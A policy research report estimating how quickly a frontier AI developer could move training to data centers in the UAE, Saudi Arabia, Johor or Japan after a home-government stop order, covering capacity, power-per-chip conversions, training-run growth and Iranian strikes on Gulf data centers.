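# Gulf and Asian AI data centers and how quickly frontier AI training could move abroad

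## What is the relocation window, and why would foreign data centers shorten it?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. It trains them in AI data centers, which are groups of buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The United States has more large AI data centers than any other country, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks them through satellite images and permits. Companies and governments are now building others in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia's Johor state and elsewhere in Asia.

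If a developer's home government (the government of the country where it is headquartered) orders it to stop training, courts and regulators can enforce that order against its offices, staff and machines at home. They cannot enforce it directly at a data center in Abu Dhabi, so the home government has to work through export rules, banks, or the host government (the government of the country where the data center is located). A developer that does not want to stop therefore has a reason to look for a site abroad.

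Proposals to slow AI development already have support inside the industry. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A developer might also want to leave the US even if no one ordered it to stop. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists restrictive regulation, democratic backsliding and the use of government power against a company among the possible motives.

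The relocation window starts when a developer decides to move training abroad or is ordered to stop training at home, and it ends when training restarts in another country. The developer loses that time, but the home government can use it to negotiate with the host country, tighten export rules or freeze payments. A shorter window leaves the government less time to act.

### The parts of the window

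A relocating developer has to find enough computing capacity abroad, get legal permission to use it, move its models and training data there, and make its training software work on the new machines. Adapting the software should be easier for a company like Anthropic that already trains on chips from three makers. This report is about finding capacity and getting permission.

These parts can overlap, since a developer can negotiate for a site while its lawyers apply for licenses. The window is therefore usually shorter than the sum of its parts, but at least as long as the longest one.

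Having enough chips abroad doesn't guarantee permission to use them, because nearly all of them are American designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which restrict what American technology may go to other countries. Redwood Research argues that the president could use these rules to stop a developer from shipping its chips out of the country. A company that rents chips already in the Gulf doesn't need to ship any, so foreign data centers weaken that part of the argument. They do less to weaken the rest of it, which is that the president could also block the company's payments and the transfer of its models, and cut it off from new chips.

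Finding capacity has been the slowest part because developers have mostly had to build it. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI data showing that large AI sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A developer that started with empty land on the day of the order would probably fall behind the frontier before its new site began operating.

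Building a data center is faster when the building already exists. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a profile of a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, says construction began in April 2024, when crews started converting a former Electrolux building. A little over four months later, the site had computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and by February 2025 it had twice that.

Renting is even faster. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed with SpaceX, the site's owner, to use all of Colossus 1, and said it would get more than 300 megawatts (MW) and over 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month". Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using the site at the start of June. This example makes renting look somewhat faster than it would usually be. The month starts when the agreement was signed, so it excludes any earlier negotiations. Both companies are American, so no export question arose. SpaceX could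 also spare the whole site because its AI division had moved its main training work to a newer data center, Colossus 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which draws on a report by the South Korean investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. Even after a large correction for these advantages, renting would still take less than two or three years.

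Foreign data centers would shorten the window if they open on schedule, because a developer that needed one would not have to wait years for construction. This is true even if their owners aren't planning for relocation. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, power largely determines where companies put AI data centers. The Gulf states can add power quickly. In late 2024, researchers interviewed by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, attributed the Gulf's appeal to a shortage of electricity in the United States and to the Gulf's lighter permitting and ready money. One of them, Konstantin Pilz, also said that Washington has less influence over how people use computing power when more of it is abroad.

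### Announced, under construction, operating, obtainable

That condition is far from certain, and headlines about data centers tend to obscure this. Announced capacity is what a site's owners say they will build. Capacity under construction is what builders have started on. Operating capacity is the power, cooling and installed chips that work today. Obtainable capacity is the part of operating capacity that a newcomer could get, given the existing tenants, the law and the host government's consent.

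Suppose the owners of a data center campus announce 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, of capacity. Two years later, construction has started on 500 MW, and 200 MW is running. Of the running capacity, tenants hold long contracts for 150 MW, and the host government keeps 20 MW for its own agencies. A developer arriving from abroad could rent the remaining 30 MW, or 3% of the announced capacity, if nobody refused it a license.

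Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, plans a 1.5 GW campus with the developer DataVolt at Oxagon on the Red Sea. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the partners have begun building the first 100 MW. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that the cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. If Nebius takes all of that from the first phase, a newcomer could hope to rent perhaps 50 MW of the planned 1.5 GW when that phase opens.

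How much capacity a company could obtain also depends on which company it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the Abu Dhabi campus as under construction, projected 1,000 MW for early 2028, and named OpenAI as the user. Little of that capacity would be available to a rival. OpenAI would not need to displace another tenant, so its obstacles would be legal and political.

Outsiders can measure operating capacity much better than planned capacity or tenancy. Epoch AI estimates operating capacity largely from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and its *Methodology* puts 80% of these estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Plans are less reliable because owners shrink, delay or pause them. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of a large site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Tenancy is the hardest to measure because contracts between AI companies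 and data center owners are often secret, so any figure for obtainable capacity is partly a guess about those contracts.

### From megawatts to chips

Owners usually state a data center's size as electrical power, but developers care about how much computing its chips can do. Two Gulf cases allow a rough conversion from power to computing.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati firm G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of these chips are enough to fill a 100 MW data center. That works out to about 2.9 kilowatts (kW) per chip.

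In the other case, Humain announced an expansion of up to 84 MW in October 2026 and estimated that it would support about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is 3.1 kW per chip. At roughly 3 kW per chip, 1 GW supports about 330,000 chips, and the 30 MW left over in the invented example supports about 10,000.

Of the 3 kW total, the chip itself draws about 1.2 kW, and the rest goes to the equipment around it. Epoch AI breaks this down for a data center running at its peak. The other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors and internal connections, multiply the chip's own power by 1.53. Network switches and management computers multiply the result by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4, for a combined factor of 2.44.

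The close match between the two Gulf cases is partly luck. Humain's 84 MW combines about 6,000 Blackwell chips on 14 MW with about 21,000 chips from the newer Vera Rubin generation on 70 MW. The Blackwell part uses less than 3 kW per chip and the Vera Rubin part uses more. In Japan, the Noetra consortium plans a 140 MW site with 27,500 Rubin chips, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). That is about 5 kW per chip, which is higher than in either Gulf case.

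| Site or plan | Power | Chips | Power per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW (computing equipment only) | about 230,000, mostly older | 1.5 kW | Epoch AI |
| Humain expansion, Blackwell part | 14 MW | about 6,000 | 2.3 kW | EconoTimes |
| November 2025 approvals, each company | 100 MW | 35,000 Blackwell | 2.9 kW | Just Security |
| Humain expansion, Rubin part | 70 MW | about 21,000 | 3.3 kW | EconoTimes |
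| Noetra, Japan | 140 MW | 27,500 Rubin | 5.1 kW | James |

Some of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count as power. Epoch AI separates IT power, which feeds the computing equipment, from total facility power, which includes cooling and losses. It usually assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power at the sites of hyperscalers (very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google) and 1.4 times elsewhere. Announcements often leave unclear which kind of power they mean. If "1 GW" refers to IT power, the site could hold roughly 470,000 Blackwell chips rather than 330,000. The figure of 3 kW per chip is therefore good enough for judging whether a site holds ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand, but too crude for much finer estimates.

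Chip counts are also misleading when the chips differ in age. Epoch AI therefore converts each count to the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip two generations older than Rubin, that would do the same work. Colossus 1, in Memphis, has about 810 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI projects about 2,020 for Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, in early 2028, so each megawatt there would do about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Colossus 1 does now.

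### Training and inference

Whether a site suits a relocating developer depends on the kind of work it can do. Training produces a model by having chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question.

Training and inference put different demands on a data center. In a large training run, each chip handles a share of the work, then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin, so the chips need very fast connections and one slow chip delays all the rest. Inference is far easier to split up, because a small group of chips can answer one user while another group, in a different building or country, answers someone else.

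Colossus 1 shows how mixed chips can limit a site that looks large enough on paper. SpaceX's AI division built it quickly with the chips it could get, roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the faster GB200s. In training, the fast chips had to wait for the slow ones. The site reportedly used 11% of its theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google, according to Tom's Hardware. Mixed chips waste much of a site's training capacity, but they don't make training impossible. The article's headline overstates the problem by saying the site "couldn't be used to train Grok", the division's own model, since the article itself calls Colossus 1 Grok's original cluster and says the training work moved elsewhere. Anthropic took the site for inference, where the mixture matters much less.

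An order to stop training might well leave a developer's inference at home alone, so the developer would have to move training, which is harder to find sites for. Ten 30 MW blocks in ten different cities would serve customers well enough, but they add up to a 300 MW training site only if very fast links join them. Capacity that American developers already have abroad may not suit training either. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, for instance, includes additional capacity in Asia and Europe, which Anthropic describes as being for inference. Whether a developer could train on machines like these would depend on how many are in one place, how similar they are and how well the network connects them. Size alone rules out most sites. For comparison, Colossus 2, the largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of, draws 1,246 MW for its computing equipment.

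## How large must a foreign site be to host a frontier training run?

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so what a foreign site would need can only be estimated. A frontier run at the end of 2026 probably needs about 500 MW of IT power, and that figure is rising quickly.

### Sites and training runs at the end of 2026

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States.

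| Site | Owner | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 0.77 million |

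New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there. The estimates also change quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle.

A training run can be much smaller than the site it runs on. Three companies share Colossus 2, for example, and most sites also serve customers and run experiments. A developer could also link several sites to host a run too large for any one of them, but in June 2026 Epoch AI said this was uncommon and had been demonstrated only below frontier scale.

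The largest training run with a public compute estimate is still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from what is now SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5×10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition, and that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1×10^25. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, wrote with Epoch AI, reports that GPT-4's chips drew 22 MW, while the Memphis site that trained Grok 4 had a peak capacity of around 150 MW.

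The computation in frontier language model training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 uses about 5×10^27 FLOP. The number of chips this takes depends on their speed, how much of that speed the run achieves, and how long it lasts:

- An H100 can do at most about 2×10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time and power.
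- Training runs typically achieve 30–40% of the theoretical maximum, according to EPRI.
- Many frontier runs lasted close to 100 days in early 2025. If they have lengthened by 20% a year, they now last about 140 days.

At 35% of its maximum speed, one H100 does about 8.4×10^21 operations in 140 days, so the run needs about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. A site like it would need about 500 MW of IT power.

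An estimate based on power instead of computation gives a similar answer. EPRI estimated that the largest runs used around 100 MW in early 2025 and forecast growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use 450–750 MW at the end of 2026. These figures include cooling, so IT power would be roughly 350–600 MW.

OpenAI could supply a run of this size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has disclosed that its total capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training, and it has committed to spending roughly three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

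The true requirement could still be half or twice 500 MW, because no one outside the companies has measured a run this large. All five sites in the table exceed 500 MW. The foreign site closest to that size in Epoch AI's list is a campus in Johor with 473 MW.

### The required size in 2028 and 2030

The power a frontier run needs grows more slowly than its computation, because developers run their chips for longer and because newer chips do more work per watt. EPRI combines these as follows:

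growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

If computation grows 4 times a year, run length 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times, power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 times a year.

EPRI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Epoch AI's newer estimate, a factor of 5 a year, covers language models since 2020. EPRI estimates that energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.26 to 1.4 a year, and the higher figure is based on the most widely used AI chips.

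Training runs can't keep getting longer at their recent pace. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, developers would reach that limit around 2027. EPRI therefore assumes that run length will grow more slowly, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year.

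The three cases below all start from 500 MW at the end of 2026. Run length grows 1.2 times a year, which takes a 100-day run in early 2025 to about nine months by mid-2030. Efficiency grows 1.4 times a year. Only the growth in computation differs:

- **Low:** 2.5 times a year, the rate at which the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs would then take a roughly constant share of new chips.
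- **Middle:** 3.3 times a year, the rate at which the computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.
- **High:** 4.2 times a year, EPRI's long-run trend.

In the middle case, the power requirement roughly doubles each year (3.3 ÷ (1.2 × 1.4) ≈ 2). Over the year and a half to mid-2028, it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, to 1.4 GW. The chip counts are based on Colossus 2's computing capacity per megawatt, which is assumed to grow by a factor of 1.4 each year.

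| Case | Growth in power per year | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5× | 0.9 GW (1.8 million H100-equivalents) | 2.1 GW (8 million) |
| Middle | 2.0× | 1.4 GW (2.8 million) | 5.7 GW (22 million) |
| High | 2.5× | 2.0 GW (3.9 million) | 12 GW (47 million) |

If computation kept growing fivefold each year, the run would need about 23 GW by mid-2030. That would be at least a sixth of the 120–140 GW that EPRI projects for all AI worldwide in 2030, which seems too much for a single run.

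Published projections are mostly in the upper part of this range. EPRI projects 1–2 GW per run by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, including cooling. Epoch AI earlier projected that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 GW in 2030 if power requirements kept doubling every year. Neither is a forecast of what utilities can deliver. EPRI says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, and expects growth in computation to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s.

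Construction plans are a useful check on the 2028 figures. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft plans to have 2,263 MW at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin by the second quarter of 2028, which would be enough even for the high case. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

The power of the largest data center has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since mid-2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record-setting sites planned for 2028 have only about half the power this trend predicts. Epoch AI also fitted a separate trend to the planned sites and found growth by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same as in the low case. It considers this weak evidence of a slowdown because it rests on five unfinished sites. The middle case is therefore a reasonable guess for 2028. For 2030, the high case is almost six times the low one, and there are few construction plans to narrow the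 gap.

### Why a new site may already be too small

Gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a company starts building a 500 MW site at the end of 2026, when 500 MW is enough for a frontier run. By the time the site opens in early 2029, a frontier run would need about 2.1 GW in the middle case, and the site would have less than a quarter of that. In the low case, it would have 43% of the capacity needed.

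This example is generous because it assumes the new site opens with the latest chips. An existing site that keeps its 2026 chips falls behind faster. In the middle case, the computing speed needed for a frontier run grows by a factor of 2.75 each year, so a site that started with enough would have only 12% of the required speed after the same 2.1 years. Its owner could replace the chips, but a site outside the United States would probably need American permission again.

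Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the Abu Dhabi campus would have 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. That is more than any data center has today, but only a little over half of what Hyperion should have by then.

### Training on a smaller site

A developer can start a frontier training run at a smaller site instead of waiting for a full-size one, but the run will take longer. Because the run needs a fixed amount of computation, its length is roughly inversely proportional to the site's capacity. A run that takes 100 days at a full-size site would take about 200 days at a site with half the capacity and about 500 days at one with a fifth.

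Using a smaller site delays the finished model but doesn't lengthen the relocation window, which ends when training restarts. A developer could therefore restart training within weeks of an order to stop and still be more than a year from finishing the model.

The delay also limits how small a site is worth using. A 140-day run that needs 500 MW would take nine months on about 260 MW. On 160 MW it would take between 14 and 15 months, which is the theoretical maximum length for a training run that EPRI cites from earlier research. If a run takes longer than that, a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish a better model by the same date.

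Capacity can also grow during the run. Suppose a developer starts a 100-day run at S = 0.2, and after 200 days the owner opens a second phase that doubles the site. By then the developer has done 40 days' worth of work. The other 60 days' worth takes 150 days at S = 0.4, so the run finishes after 350 days instead of 500.

The 1/S rule is only approximate, and there are several situations in which it fails.

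**Memory.** Memory requirements rule out only very small sites. The chips must together hold the model and the extra numbers that the training software uses to adjust it. In a common setup, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers). A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 160 terabytes, about as much memory as 850 Blackwell chips have. Intermediate results need additional memory, but a 30 MW site with about 10,000 chips should still have enough.

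The rule works only if each chip does as much useful work as it would at a frontier-scale site. The mixed chips at Colossus 1 reportedly ran at only about a quarter of the efficiency that Meta and Google achieve, so training on a similar mix would take about four times as long as the chip count suggests.

Splitting a run between sites causes a similar problem. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in multiple metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly built training clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. EPRI thinks that data centers thousands of miles apart could in principle stay synchronized, but training becomes less efficient as the distance grows, and the sites need a lot of fiber-optic cable between them. Several half-size sites in different countries are therefore a poor substitute for one large site.

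S has to measure computing speed rather than megawatts because computing speed per megawatt depends on the chip generation. A 500 MW site with the same chips as Colossus 1 would have about 810 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2, so its S would be about 0.7 even though it has enough power.

Older chips can be even slower than this in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. The model produces answers fastest when it fits entirely in the memory of one tightly connected group of chips. A 10-trillion-parameter model takes up at least 5 terabytes, even in a 4-bit format. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about 14 terabytes of memory, but a standard server with eight H100s has only 0.64 terabytes, so the model would have to be split across many servers with slower connections between them.

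### Could a much smaller site be enough?

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. EPRI cites an estimate that the computation language models need to achieve similar results has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If this continues, a developer could match today's best models a year from now with a third of the capacity required today, in a training run of the same length. In a more extreme case, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 3 model on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computation, and needed only around 3 MW.

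The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

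Developers find such improvements through experiments, most of which are much smaller than a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A relocated developer could spread its experiments over several sites that are too small for a frontier run.

Rivals can use better algorithms too, and they can run them on larger sites. EPRI notes that efficiency gains have not slowed the growth in computing so far and may encourage companies to spend more. A relocated developer with a fixed number of chips would keep improving, but in the middle case its share of the required computing speed would fall to 36% after one year and 13% after two. It would also need chips for experiments, so moving a whole research program rather than one run could take well over 500 MW.

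How large a foreign site must be depends on whether the developer's rivals are still training. If one company leaves the United States to escape rules that its competitors accept, those competitors keep Colossus 2, Abilene and other large US sites, and the company needs a site of similar size to keep up. If the US government stops all frontier training at home, the remaining competition is mostly Chinese and has much less computing power at any one site. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A 200 MW site with chips like those at Colossus 2 would have more than twice Horinger's capacity. A developer could therefore gain the most from a fairly small foreign site if all US frontier training stopped.

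### How much computing power is outside the United States?

The United States probably has between half and three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. The higher figure comes from Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, which had about 75% of its computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total and may have missed a lot of Chinese capacity in particular.

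EPRI assumed a lower share, with 5 GW of the world's 10 GW of AI capacity in the United States in 2025. It noted that the United States used 45% of the electricity consumed by data centers of all kinds and that its share of AI data centers was probably higher. Europe has about 5% of AI computing power, according to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI. Epoch AI's current database is larger and more recent, but it concentrates on the United States, so it can't establish the U.S. share.

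Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a quarter to a half of these are outside the United States, that is 5 to 10 million. Subtracting 15% of the world total for China leaves about 2 to 7 million. Even the low end is more than three times the 600,000 that a frontier run needs at the end of 2026. But these chips are scattered over many sites and most already have users, so a relocating developer would have trouble finding enough of them in one place.

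New projects may change this. North America's share of the power proposed for data centers over 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, as companies announced more gigawatt campuses there. Many of these projects may never be built, and most of the rest will open in 2028 or later, when a frontier run is likely to need at least 0.9 GW.

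## How far along is the UAE's AI campus, and what has the war with Iran changed?

The UAE is building what the US government has called the largest AI campus outside the United States, with 5 GW of planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. At the start of December 2026, nobody had confirmed that any of it was running. Two buildings totaling 200 MW were due to open before the end of the year. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has probably slowed the work, and Emirati officials may now spread most of the campus over several sites.

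### From announcement to construction

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus on May 15, 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it will cover 10 square miles and serve American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies. G42, the Emirati firm that received one of the November 2025 chip approvals, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and Sheikh Mohamed's brother, controls G42.

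The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW group of data centers. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture through which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build AI data centers. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the Emirati president's website, G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia will supply its GB300 systems, which use Blackwell chips. Cisco will provide security and networking, and SoftBank is also a partner. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is in charge of construction.

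The partners have presented the campus largely as a place for inference. In its announcement, the Commerce Department noted that nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, close enough for fast responses. But GB300 systems can also train models, and 1 GW of them in one place would be well suited to a large training run.

The opening date has slipped by about three months, a modest delay for a construction site in a war. In May 2025 the partners promised the first 200 MW in 2026. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that more precise date and said workers had already poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete. By June 2026 the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna said the project was on track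 for the fourth quarter, as Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

### Was the first phase running by December 2026?

The UAE campus probably wasn't operating as of November 23, 2026, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI listed no operating capacity there when it updated its page that day, and it projected that both buildings would be running on December 1. Neither figure is based on recent high-resolution satellite imagery, since Epoch AI's latest such image dates from November 16, 2025, more than three months before the war.

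Crews began clearing land for the two buildings in June 2025. The November image shows both partly built, with no clear sign of work on any others. To estimate when they would open, Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The Ajman building has since fallen more than a year behind schedule and is now also due in December 2026.

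In July 2026, Just Security cited satellite images suggesting that construction was progressing despite the fighting. In late October, G42 still expected the first 200 MW in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. An opening in December or early 2027 would fit this evidence.

The first phase could open with some of its space empty for lack of chips. At the conversion rates given earlier, 200 MW is enough for about 66,000 Blackwell chips if the figure includes cooling, or about 94,000 if it refers to IT power, as Epoch AI assumes. The US approval of November 2025 covered only 35,000 chips for G42, roughly a third to a half of what the buildings could hold. Just Security reports, without giving a number, that only a "first batch" had arrived by early July 2026. Later that month the United States stopped requiring a license for each purchase,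 so G42 has been able to buy more since then, but it isn't known how many more it has received.

If the first phase fills up, Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of 253,000 H100s. That is about 42% of what a frontier run now needs, so a run that would otherwise take 140 days would take about 11 months there, even with every chip in both buildings. This is slow but still short enough to be worthwhile, at least for OpenAI, which already has a claim to the site.

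### The rest of Stargate UAE

G42 said in October 2025 that it would finish the full 1 GW in five phases within three years, or by about October 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is earlier, January 2028. The first two buildings, of 100 MW each, were on course to take about a year and a half. If work on eight more had started together in December 2025, the site would reach 1 GW in the third quarter of 2027, but Epoch AI thinks staggered starts are more likely.

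This estimate depends on construction that no one had seen at the time of Epoch AI's last good image. It also doesn't explicitly account for the war, which began soon after work on the eight buildings would have had to start.

In the middle case from the previous section, a frontier run needs about 1 GW at the start of 2028 and about 2 GW a year later. Stargate UAE would therefore be just large enough for a relocating developer if it were complete in January 2028, but about half the required size if it were finished a year later. It might be too small even in January 2028. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in two years could use chips equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s, more than the 2.0 million it expects at Stargate UAE.

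Power is unlikely to be what holds up the first gigawatt. The US announcement said the campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) describes a $9.8 billion program by Abu Dhabi's power companies to support AI, which includes:

- a 1 GW gas plant in Dhafra
- 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries
- new grid infrastructure.

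The solar project is meant to deliver a steady 1 GW day and night, so it needs far more than 1 GW of panels. Fully charged, its batteries could supply 1 GW for 19 hours. The energy publication MEES reports that both the gas plant and the solar project are due in 2027. Work on the solar project began in October 2025, and the gas plant's owners completed its financing that December.

The two projects would together supply about 2 GW, enough for Stargate UAE and its cooling, but other data centers may also draw on them. The whole 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No firm schedule has emerged for the 4 GW beyond Stargate UAE.

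### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

After US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can switch to another if one fails. In the UAE, the attack took two of three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, considers it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler.

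Iran then threatened the new campus directly. In April its armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has come under attack during the war, so the data center is at some risk even when Iran is aiming at the base.

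In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again, and satellite images showed damage to two of them. According to Fattah and colleagues, a spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the attack had targeted "a major information-processing asset of the enemy." Iran and the United States exchanged further strikes around the start of September. The September Reuters report listed the attacks on Amazon but none on Stargate UAE.

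Owners can't count on civilian status to protect their sites. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that a data center that trains battlefield AI or supports military logistics is neither purely civilian nor clearly military. The Revolutionary Guards' statement suggests that Iran is willing to treat ordinary American cloud facilities as military targets too.

A training run is more vulnerable to attack than most cloud services. An online shop can move to another zone within minutes, but a frontier run needs most of the chips at a site to work together for months. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, more than six months after the first attack, which is probably longer than a frontier run takes. A strike wouldn't necessarily erase earlier work, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can store them elsewhere.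 But a developer that had already moved its training to the region would have to move again, to another site of similar size, to continue.

### One campus or many sites?

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, September 11, 2026), a Reuters report. Reuters spoke to six people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of a single 10-square-mile campus.

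To protect the buildings, the officials are also considering putting some underground and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have mountains. Other options include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

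G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. This is consistent with the other account, because Khazna can finish the first buildings on schedule while officials redesign everything after them, and G42 didn't deny this. Still, all six sources were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect cost and schedule.

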